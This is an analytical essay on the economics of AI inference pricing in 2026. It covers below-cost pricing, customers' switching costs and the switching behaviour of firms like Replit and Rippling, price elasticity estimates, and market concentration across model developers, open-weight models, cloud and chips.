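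A price below the current cost can still be profitable if costs fall. If the cost of serving falls steadily from $6 to $2 per million tokens over a one-year contract, a fixed price of $5 loses money for the first three months but makes an average profit of $1 over the year.

Idle chips can also make it profitable to sell below average cost. At night, the invented company's extra requests cost it only $1 per million tokens in electricity. Selling those tokens at $3 per million adds $2 of profit per million, even though $3 is half the average variable cost. DeepSeek's off-peak prices and OpenAI's discount for customers who can wait both fit this explanation. Anthropic's price cuts in September don't, because the company was short of chips then. The explanation could apply to Anthropic in 2027 if its new data centers open before it has enough customers to fill them.

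Companies also charge different customers different prices for the same thing, as airlines do. A programmer paying out of pocket is more sensitive to price than a large business, so it makes sense to sell the programmer a cheap subscription and charge the business API rates. This explains why a subscription costs much less than the same tokens on the API. Price sensitivity can't by itself explain charging a customer less than the extra cost of serving them, since the seller would be better off without that customer.

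### What each explanation predicts

A later price rise won't settle which explanation is right, because ordinary product promotion also loses money at first and has to earn it back, as Kaplow (2017) notes in *Recoupment and Predatory Pricing Analysis*. Better evidence is who gets the low price, what happens to margins as costs fall, and whether the discount continues once its supposed purpose is gone.

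| Explanation | Who gets the low price | What should happen later | Fit to AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | New customers, or everyone while the market is growing fast | Prices rise, or fall more slowly than costs, by no more than customers would lose by leaving | Possible for average subscribers, poor for the heaviest ones |
| Two-sided platform | The side that the other side pays to reach | Users keep paying little or nothing while revenue from the other side grows | Good for free ChatGPT, poor for APIs |
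| Network effects | Early users | One product takes most of the market and its discounts end | Weak |
| Experience and data | Users whose activity teaches the seller the most | The seller's costs or quality pull ahead of rivals that have fewer users | Weak for chat, possible for coding agents |
| Investor-funded predation | Customers of the rivals under attack | Rivals leave and early investors sell their shares, whether or not high prices follow | Poor for Anthropic, doubtful for OpenAI, partial for Cursor in early 2026 |
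| Competition after training costs are spent | Everyone | Prices stay near serving costs until sellers leave or their models become more distinct | Good for similar open-weight models, poor for the best closed ones |
| Falling serving costs | Everyone, especially on long contracts | Margins recover without a price rise | Good for cuts that came with cheaper models |
| Idle chips | Customers who can wait or buy off-peak | Discounts disappear when chips are busy | Good for DeepSeek's off-peak prices and OpenAI's discount for waiting |
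| Different prices for different customers | Price-sensitive groups | Price gaps last, but no group pays less than its extra cost | Good for the gap between subscriptions and APIs, poor for losses on heavy users |

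## Do low prices make customers dependent?

Businesses are coming to depend on AI, and low prices have probably contributed. There is much less evidence that low prices tie them to one AI company. In 2026 some of Anthropic's large customers moved most of their work to OpenAI within a few months, and one needed only hours of programming to switch.

### Needing AI and needing one supplier

Suppose a software firm pays $200,000 a year for AI tools that save it $1 million a year, and a rival seller offers equally good tools at the same price. Switching would cost the firm $30,000 in staff time. The firm would be $800,000 a year worse off without any AI tools, but losing only its current supplier would cost it $30,000 once. It depends heavily on AI, but its supplier could raise the price by only about 15% before switching would save the firm money within a year.

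Use of AI has grown quickly as prices have fallen. Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites, runs a gateway that gives them access to many companies' models. In July 2026, the gateway's token volume rose 59% and spending rose 37%, while the average price per token fell 13.6%, according to Vercel figures cited by the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. By October the gateway's cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level and total spending was still growing, according to Woolf. Lower prices don't explain all of this growth, because the models also improved over those months and Vercel's gateway may have been gaining customers.

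Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending even faster. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier, including those who have since left, now pay about nine times as much in total, even though token prices have fallen. These customers rely on AI far more than they did. But they may still be able to switch suppliers, and a bigger bill gives them more reason to compare prices.

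### What it costs to change supplier

A company that builds software on a model usually tunes its instructions (prompts) to that model and keeps a set of test cases to check the answers. A different model may fail some of the tests. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its Sol model, so running 2,000 tests with 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would cost $30. The larger expense is the engineers' time to study the failures and rewrite the prompts, and AI models can now do part of that work. Cheap inference therefore reduces this cost of switching models.

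Agents also need connections to a company's files, databases and other software. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardizes these connections, and OpenAI and Google also support it, so a company can usually keep them when it changes models. Switching is harder if the supplier also runs the agent. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, a service still in beta, provides the machines on which an agent works and keeps track of its progress, for $0.08 per hour of activity on top of the token price. A customer who left would have to rebuild this setup elsewhere.

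Stored memory probably matters more to people who use an app than to companies that use an API. An API request contains everything the model needs, so the customer holds its own records. The Claude app, by contrast, keeps a user's projects, memories and reusable instructions. Users could copy most of this as text, but someone who has built it up over a year may not want to bother.

An employer's lawyers and security staff usually have to approve how an AI company handles data before employees can send it confidential material. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems Anthropic had with its Fable models in the third quarter, so a customer may have to consider approval even when it wants another model from the same supplier. Cloud platforms reduce this approval work. A company that already buys from Microsoft, for example, can choose between Claude and OpenAI's models without adding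 a vendor.

Staff habits are harder to measure, but sellers evidently think they are worth paying for. Atomicwork, a company that automates IT support, is training its new engineers on OpenAI's coding agent Codex instead of Anthropic's Claude Code because it received free credits from OpenAI and from a venture firm that has invested in both companies. *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Atomicwork still expects to spend about $2 million on Claude Code this year, against almost $300,000 on Codex. This spending suggests that its experienced engineers have mostly stayed with the tool they know.

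### Customers who moved for a discount

Changing models can take almost no work. Woolf notes that programmers can do it with a toggle in coding tools such as OpenCode and Zed. Developers whose software buys tokens through the OpenRouter marketplace only have to change the model name in its requests. OpenRouter can also automatically choose the cheapest or fastest host and switch to a backup model if the first one fails. In late 2025 it charged 5.5% on purchases of credit, so a company spending $1 million a year would have paid about $55,000 in fees.

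In October 2026, The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* reported that OpenAI's discounts were winning over Anthropic's customers. The table combines those findings with details from Parekh and from Sina Finance's *OpenAI降价抢单成效显著 多家Anthropic客户编码* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI's price cuts are winning orders").

| Customer | OpenAI's offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rippling (HR software) | Lower prices than Anthropic's | From May to October, OpenAI's share of its coding work rose from 16% to 52% and Anthropic's fell from 57% to 18% |
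| Replit (coding app) | More than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year | It moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI |
| DataCamp (corporate training) | 40% off, on condition that it uses Codex | It received the offer while still a large Anthropic customer |
| A US bank | 500 ChatGPT seats for about what it had paid for 250 | It took the seats, having begun to move some work to Claude |

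By Rippling's figures, models from other companies did 27% of its coding work in May and 30% in October. Rippling was already multi-homing (using several suppliers at once), which must have made it easier to shift work from one to another.

Replit changed its code in hours and moved its products in a few days, less time than it had spent negotiating its previous contract with Anthropic. A 30% discount on $100 million a year saves $30 million, or about $82,000 a day. If the move had taken fifty engineers a full week, at $5,000 each, the discount would have covered that $250,000 in about three days.

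These cases can't show how common such moves are, because customers who stay with their supplier rarely make the news. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% in the third quarter. Price may also not have been the only reason customers left. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But whether customers left for a better price or a better model, their switching costs weren't high enough to stop them.

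The bank stayed with OpenAI and now pays less than $7 per seat per month, when the usual price is above $20. It would have had a hard time getting that deal if OpenAI had thought the bank couldn't switch suppliers.

Some customers also leave because their supplier has become a competitor. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to Sacra. SpaceX, which had an option to buy Cursor, bought the company in June. Parekh reports that Cursor has since been moving business from Anthropic to OpenAI and to SpaceX's Grok models.

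### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

The most detailed study of this question is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), by four economists, two of them at Microsoft and one partly at Amazon. It uses prices and daily token counts collected from OpenRouter's website for most of 2025, and Microsoft's records of which models each Azure cloud customer used between July 2023 and June 2025.

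To measure the effect of price, they compared hosts that sell the same open-weight model. If one host cuts its price and gains traffic relative to the other hosts of that model on the same day, the quality of the model can't be the reason. Their equation is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\log Q_{imt} = \beta \log P_{imt} + \theta X_{imt} + \gamma_{mt} + \delta_{im} + \varepsilon_{imt}$$

where $Q_{imt}$ is the number of tokens that host $i$ processed with model $m$ on day $t$, $P_{imt}$ is the host's input price and $X_{imt}$ covers its speed and the longest text it accepts. The term $\gamma_{mt}$ absorbs anything that affected all hosts of the model that day, such as a burst of publicity, $\delta_{im}$ absorbs lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation, and $\varepsilon_{imt}$ is whatever remains. The number of interest is $\beta$, the price elasticity, which is the percentage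 change in tokens sold when the price rises by 1%.

| What the estimate controls for, besides speed and text length | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each day, and lasting differences between hosts | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is probably too small, because better models cost more and also attract more users. Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate, in which a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens.

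That is a surprisingly weak response when every host sells the same model. By the textbook pricing rule, a seller with an elasticity of −1.11 makes the most profit by charging $1.11/(1.11-1)$, or about ten times, its marginal cost. With more than 20 hosts offering some models, none of them could keep that up for long. Buyers probably respond much more over several months than they do from one day to the next. Still, the estimate suggests that many developers don't chase the cheapest host every day, even though OpenRouter's software can do it for them. (The software also makes some of the choices in the data, so the elasticity isn't purely a measure of what developers prefer.)

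The elasticity does not show how readily customers move between OpenAI and Anthropic. Closed models cost nearly the same wherever they are sold, so Demirer and colleagues could not apply their method to them. To study competition between developers, they looked at what happened when a new model came out. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely lost any traffic. The users who switched may have been tied to Anthropic, or they may just have thought its models were better for coding, but they upgraded quickly either way. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin's earlier paper on the same marketplace, found that demand for an improved model settles within a few weeks.

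Price differences between models are also hard to interpret. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, interprets a similar pattern as a sign of weak price elasticity and of pricing power for closed models. But an expensive model can be popular because it is good in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Demirer and colleagues also suggest that buyers may worry about privacy or customer support.

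On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms that used several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one, so Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting. The share includes firms that used several models from the same supplier, and most of the popular closed models on Azure then came from OpenAI. It excludes firms that used only one OpenAI model on Azure but also used Claude on Amazon's cloud.

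The OpenRouter data have the opposite problem, because people who sign up for a service that makes switching easy are probably more willing to switch than most. Both datasets also end before the price war of 2026, when buyers had much more to gain from shopping around.

### Contracts that tie customers down

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that much of its revenue isn't backed by long-term commitments and that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn adds that the company is trying to change this by moving businesses to multi-year contracts they can't cancel. These customers promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a lower price per token.

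A customer that has signed such a contract owes the minimum whether or not it uses the tokens, so using them costs nothing extra. A firm that owes Anthropic $10 million this year gains nothing by moving that part of its work to OpenAI, even at 40% off. OpenAI can compete only for work above the minimum. Switching is therefore expensive until the contract ends, even if changing the software would take only an afternoon.

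The tie is much weaker above the agreed amount. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (2026) cites managers at three software firms who said that Anthropic ends a customer's discount once the customer has used up what its contract covers. The customer then has to negotiate a new agreement or pay more for every further token. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that OpenAI has been more flexible. Anthropic's policy may push customers to commit to more, but it also gives them a reason to send their next project to a competitor. The code-review company CodeRabbit responded by spreading its work over several suppliers.

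The amount of business under contract is growing, though not as fast as sales. Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of June and $13.8 billion at the end of September. At the sales rate of each quarter, that was about 85 days of revenue in June and 75 days in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) notes that the timing of this revenue depends on how much customers use. Some of it may be years away, so the share of next year's sales that Anthropic can count on is even smaller than these figures suggest. (Accounting rules let companies leave out some contracts of a year or less, which could make the true total larger.)

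Many buyers also have good reason to refuse long contracts. "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," said Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A firm that signed a three-year contract in early 2026 would have locked in a discount on prices that have since fallen sharply, unless the discount was a percentage off the current list price.

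### What customers did when a cheap deal ended

If low prices made customers dependent, most should have stayed when prices rose. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test.

In June 2025 Cursor changed its $20 plan from 500 fast requests a month to $20 worth of model use at API prices, which heavy users could go through in days. Many complained about unexpected charges, and in July Cursor apologized and offered refunds. Some subscribers presumably left, but Cursor's annualized revenue roughly doubled between June and November, to $1 billion, so customers as a group were evidently willing to accept metered prices. This growth is weak evidence that they were locked in, though, because much of the new revenue came from people who joined after the change and could have picked another tool.

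In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting heavy users of other companies' agents run them on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. They could pay by the token, use Anthropic's own tools or leave. Anthropic's business didn't visibly suffer. That month it passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending management company. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. But these subscribers cost more to serve than they paid, so Anthropic could have lost all of them without much effect on revenue, and its profit might even have gone up. Later usage limits also frustrated many customers, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

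Replit provides the clearest test. It had planned to stay with Anthropic, which then refused to extend an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spending more. Replit took OpenAI's offer instead. Anthropic tried to use its position as the existing supplier to get more money from Replit, as the theory of switching costs predicts, but lost most of the business.

The lead that Anthropic gained on Ramp in April didn't last. By late October the two companies were about even.

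Individual subscribers have had to keep comparing plans, too. In June, SemiAnalysis found that a $200 ChatGPT plan bought nearly twice as much use, valued at API prices, as the $200 Claude plan. By October, the Claude plan bought about five times as much as the ChatGPT plan, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* (2026), although both companies had been trimming their subsidies. Part of the reversal only reflects OpenAI's cuts to its API prices. Someone who pays month to month can switch to the better deal, but has to learn a new tool and leave some stored memory behind.

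### Which customers depend on one supplier?

The companies that resell AI inside their own products seem to depend least on any one supplier. Replit, Cursor and the coding company Cognition earn the difference between what their users pay and what they spend on tokens, so a discount adds directly to their profits. They also employ engineers who can change models quickly. Some of Anthropic's largest customers, including Cognition, Meta and Microsoft, are building their own models to reduce their Claude bills. If suppliers offered these companies low prices in 2025 and early 2026 to lock them in, the attempt has mostly failed.

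Firms like Rippling, whose engineers use AI to write the company's own software, can also move most of their work within months. Switching is probably harder for large organizations where thousands of office workers use one assistant every day, because each worker has habits and memories stored in the assistant, and the employer has to approve every new supplier. Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. No organization of that size has yet had to replace its assistant quickly after a price rise, so estimates of the cost are mostly guesswork. Customers with multi-year minimum commitments depend on their supplier until the contract ends, and those who let a supplier run their agents may find it harder to switch as such services grow.

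Low prices alone do little to keep these customers, since rivals can offer low prices too. The conditions attached to a discount can do more. OpenAI's offer to DataCamp required it to use Codex instead of Claude Code, a competitor's product, or OpenCode, a neutral tool in which engineers can change models with a toggle. A company that gives up OpenCode to get 40% off would find it harder to switch suppliers later.

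## Has cheap inference concentrated the market?

Spending on AI models has become much more concentrated since 2025, but low prices don't seem to be the main cause. Most of the gain went to Anthropic, which charges some of the highest prices. Low prices have mainly moved customers between the largest companies and helped open-weight models spread.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each company's market share in percent and adds up the results:

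$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten equally sized firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same score.

*2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates how businesses divided their spending on model APIs. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

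| | 2025 share | Squared | 2026 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| HHI from these three | | 2,770 | | 4,067 |

The remaining sellers have little effect on the index, since even a single company holding all of their 5% in 2026 would have added only 25 points. In a year, the market's concentration went from the equivalent of 3.6 equal-sized firms to about 2.5.

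The venture firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, instead put OpenAI first, with about 56% of companies' spending on AI models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The technology executives a16z surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google to have 18% each, which gives an HHI of about 3,460. Each investor ranked the company it had invested in first, although Menlo counts only API spending and a16z seems to count more. The companies' own results support Menlo's ranking for 2026, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was much higher than OpenAI's.

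Counting tokens instead of dollars makes the market look far less concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI of 1,149 from tokens routed through OpenRouter in July. The largest developer had 19%, and Chinese developers together had about 66%. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most buyers do, so cheap Chinese models are likely to have a smaller share elsewhere.

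A concentration index is harder to calculate for business customers, because many of them pay several suppliers. Ramp tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is about 64% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp.

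These counts treat a firm that spends $20 the same as one that spends $20 million. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. Google's position also depends heavily on whether one counts users or money. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* describes a March survey of about 500 respondents in which 40% of enterprises used Gemini and planned to keep using it, yet Menlo puts Google's share of API spending at only 9%.

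Yet another company, OpenAI, leads in a survey of the platforms on which businesses build agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 53 of 162 enterprises named OpenAI's platform as their main one in August, 39 named Google's and 18 named Anthropic's.

| Measure | Leader | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, July 2026 | One developer with 19% | About 1,150 |
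| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | OpenAI, 33% | At least 1,770 |
| Companies' model spending, forecast for 2026 (from an OpenAI investor) | OpenAI, 53% | About 3,460 |
| API spending, 2026 (from an Anthropic investor) | Anthropic, 55% | About 4,070 |

Spending is the best of these measures for judging whether a few companies could raise prices, since it shows whom customers are willing to pay. But total spending can hide differences between types of work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), using OpenRouter's 2025 token data, found that a few companies dominated programming, translation, and legal and health-related tasks. A law firm choosing a model may have fewer good options than the overall index suggests.

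### A study that found concentration falling

Du finds the opposite trend from Menlo:

| Quarter | HHI |
|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 4,558 |
| Q1 2024 | 3,215 |
| Q3 2024 | 2,650 |
| Q1 2025 | 2,290 |
| Q1 2026 | 2,086 |

Over those three years OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. Du concludes that the market is "self-correcting" and that competition authorities have less reason to step in soon.

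The direction is plausible, because OpenAI had few serious competitors in early 2023. The exact figures are much less trustworthy. Du's data consist of list prices for 318 models, records of how developers trained their models, and 62 past prices. None of these measure sales. Du acknowledges estimating market shares from proxies, but doesn't say what the proxies were.

DeepSeek's 13% suggests that the proxies don't track revenue. In Menlo's data, DeepSeek gets 15% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models, and those models get 4% of all model spending, so DeepSeek's share of the total is about 0.6%. Sales in China and other countries would raise that share, but probably not to 13%. Du's series also ends in March 2026, just before the quarter in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled.

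Du calls the last two figures "moderately concentrated", using the old US threshold of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market. The 2023 merger guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). By the newer standard, every figure in Du's table indicates a highly concentrated market.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department kept the Biden administration's 2023 merger guidelines for the sake of stability, according to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*. Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* reported in January 2026 that the FTC was applying them to AI deals, and The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* said in June 2026 that they had survived the change of administration.

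The threshold matters when companies merge. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. Merging two companies with shares $a$ and $b$ raises the index by $2ab$, because

$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

On Menlo's figures, Anthropic would meet both tests if it bought a rival with 1% of the market, which would add 110 points. The guidelines don't stop Anthropic from reaching the same share by winning customers. High concentration can also mean that the better companies are winning, a point Akimitsu takes from the economist Carl Shapiro.

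### Why the market might end up with few companies

Korinek and Vipra argued in 2024 that the costs of AI favor a small number of large developers, because a developer pays for training once no matter how many customers it serves. One general model can also do many kinds of work, so its developer can spread the training cost across several markets.

The invented company from earlier, with $70 million in training costs and serving costs of $6 per million tokens, needs a price of $13 per million tokens to cover both. A rival with an equally good model and a fifth of the sales needs $41, while one with five times the sales needs $7.40.

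Low prices make the problem worse. If every company has the same costs and an equal share of sales, the number of companies $n$ that can recover their training costs is limited by

$$n \le \frac{(p-c)\,Q}{F}$$

where $p$ is the price, $c$ the serving cost, $Q$ the whole market's sales and $F$ the cost of training a model. Suppose the market buys 100 trillion tokens a year. At $10 per million, sellers earn $400 million above their serving costs, which is enough for five companies. At $7 they earn $100 million, enough for one.

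That assumes the lower price doesn't attract more use. If customers bought four times as many tokens at $7, the market could again support five companies. Lower serving costs would also let it support more companies, because more of the price would be left to pay for training. Cheap inference therefore concentrates the market only if use grows too slowly to make up for thinner margins, or if training costs grow faster than the market.

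Menlo estimates that businesses' annual spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increased their combined share of that spending from 50% to 69%. The cost of competing with them has risen too. Anthropic's research alone probably cost nearly $10 billion in the first half of 2026.

Other evidence goes against the prediction. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. It also found that the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight over three years. Most models held that lead for only a few months. *Competition in GenAI*, published by the German think tank cep, found the market for models "notably more competitive than we anticipated".

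The OECD counts developers without weighting them by sales, so its findings are compatible with Menlo's. Many companies can make a good model, but about 95% of businesses' API spending still goes to three of them. Korinek and Vipra were broadly right about where the money would go, but no single company has captured the market, and its leader has changed. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October. But SpaceXAI has enormous computing resources, so its growth is weak evidence that a small startup could do the same.

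### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

For a company that only hosts an open-weight model, $F$ in the formula above is close to zero, so the market has room for many such hosts even if prices barely exceed serving costs. A developer with a closed model of similar quality can't charge much more without losing customers to the hosts.

The limit has been fairly loose so far. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026; roughly, "Global business AI spending reaches $176.8 billion, up 100-fold in three years") gives more detail from Menlo's report, which drew on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Open-weight models rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens that US businesses used, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Businesses still use closed models for about four fifths of their tokens, even though these cost more than five times as much on average ($0.70 per million tokens,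 against $0.13 for open-weight models).

Open-weight models probably put more pressure on the cheapest closed models than on expensive ones. OpenAI's July price cut for Luna came at a time when DeepSeek's V4 Pro offered better value. Du finds an earlier turning point in May 2024, when prices began to fall faster. DeepSeek entered the market that month at $0.14 per million input tokens, but OpenAI also launched GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original price. Du had only 16 prices from before that date, so the test can't show which company set off the change.

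Chinese developers account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi has 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American alternative, has 7%. The HHI for this part of the market is about 4,100, as high as for the whole API market, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Moonshot has to compete with other companies that host Kimi.

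American companies have been trying to catch up. Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Meta announced Ember, a model for managing agents, in November. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Ember and Ergo both came after Menlo's survey, so their effect on the market isn't known yet.

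### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) published an investigation into why American companies use these models. The reasons were ordinary ones: the models are cheap, customers can adapt them, and they perform nearly as well as the best American systems. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes the three companies that the committees studied:

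- **Airbnb** runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- **DoorDash** has put 25 Chinese model families to work, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.
- **Anysphere**, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot.

Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can reveal little about how widely companies use these models. An HHI based on developers' revenue would not count Airbnb's use of Alibaba's models.

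The chairmen believe that China is using low prices to make other countries dependent on its AI models. They write that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing, which would make this penetration pricing with the Chinese state as the investor. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which the US government later paid to remove. They also see signs that the terms are changing, since new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

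Their own evidence shows only limited dependence. DoorDash said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A company can also keep running a model it has downloaded if the developer raises its prices or stops publishing new ones. Relying on future versions is riskier. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, closed American models would face much weaker competition at the low end of the market until others filled the gap.

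*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes another way cheap open models can strengthen a developer's position. Wide use leads people to build variations, which attract more users. Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 variations on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March. This could help Chinese developers stay ahead among open-weight models, but it doesn't let them control the price of copies already in circulation.

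### What low prices have done so far

Menlo's explanation, that "money follows capability", fits the spending figures better than a subsidy does. If subsidized prices had concentrated the market, the cheapest sellers should have gained the most, but Anthropic gained 15 percentage points of API spending while earning a gross margin of about 85%. Google lost 12 points, and by November its flagship cost half as much per token as Anthropic's. In October the average price per million tokens on Ramp fell by 21%, yet the most capable models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) increased their share of spending from 67.7% to 69.5%.

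Low prices could still harm competition by driving rivals out, but there is no clear case of a frontier developer leaving the market because others sold too cheaply. The independent hosts have kept growing and seem to be doing well. Together AI and Fireworks have each passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). However, Activant is an investment firm, and revenue doesn't show whether the hosts make a profit.

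It is harder to tell whether low prices have kept companies from entering, because companies rarely announce a decision not to enter. American open-weight models are the most likely example. The House chairmen say that American developers struggle to match Chinese prices, and the top American open model placed tenth in the latest ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. But poor rankings could also reflect less effort or weaker models, and Amazon entered despite the low prices.

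The evidence is strongest for customers moving between the largest sellers, as Replit and Rippling did. These moves can lower the HHI without helping smaller sellers. If OpenAI took five percentage points of API spending from Anthropic, the HHI would fall from 4,067 to 3,877, but the shares of Google and the remaining sellers would not change.

App makers face a different problem, because the companies that sell them tokens also sell competing apps. In June, a $200 Claude subscription included up to about $8,000 of use at API prices. A coding app that bought tokens at 30% off would have paid about $5,600 to offer the same usage to each of its heaviest users. According to Menlo Ventures, sales of the AI labs' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. This raised the labs' share of coding from about 23%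 to about 70%. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) attributes that 70% to two companies.

Cursor's sale to SpaceX comes closest to being a case of low prices pushing an app maker to sell. Cursor had been losing money on its customers while its suppliers sold generous subscriptions. But its margin had since turned positive, and a company valued at $60 billion was hardly in financial distress. Access to SpaceX's computing may have been a better reason to sell than price pressure.

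A supplier could also hurt a competing app by giving it slower or less reliable service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models why a single supplier might do this when it sells API access to app makers and runs its own app. The analysis is theoretical and documents no cases. It predicts that the supplier has less incentive to do this when app makers can easily switch suppliers, as Cursor and Replit can.

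### Cloud and chips

Model developers depend on markets with very few suppliers. The table uses Akimitsu's figures, except for the AI chip index, which is the minimum implied by the leading firm's share.

| Layer | Share of the largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI chips (accelerators) | One firm, 86% | At least 7,400 |
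| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

Akimitsu argues that public debate focuses on AI models even though they are the least concentrated part of the industry. That ranking depends on measuring models by OpenRouter tokens. By Menlo's spending figures, models are about as concentrated as memory, though still much less concentrated than chips and packaging.

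Concentration in chips strongly affects token prices. Akimitsu shows that if an input makes up a share $\theta$ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about $\theta$%. Goedecke estimates that chips make up 88% of the cost of serving, so a 10% increase in chip prices would make each token almost 9% more expensive to serve.

The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia already had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, long before the price war, so cheap inference didn't create this concentration. But people use more tokens when they are cheaper, and much of the money spent on serving them goes to Nvidia. cep concludes that Nvidia's dominance has increased, despite new cloud companies and Google's in-house chips. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also finds rising concentration between December 2022 and June 2026, although it counts business relationships rather than sales.

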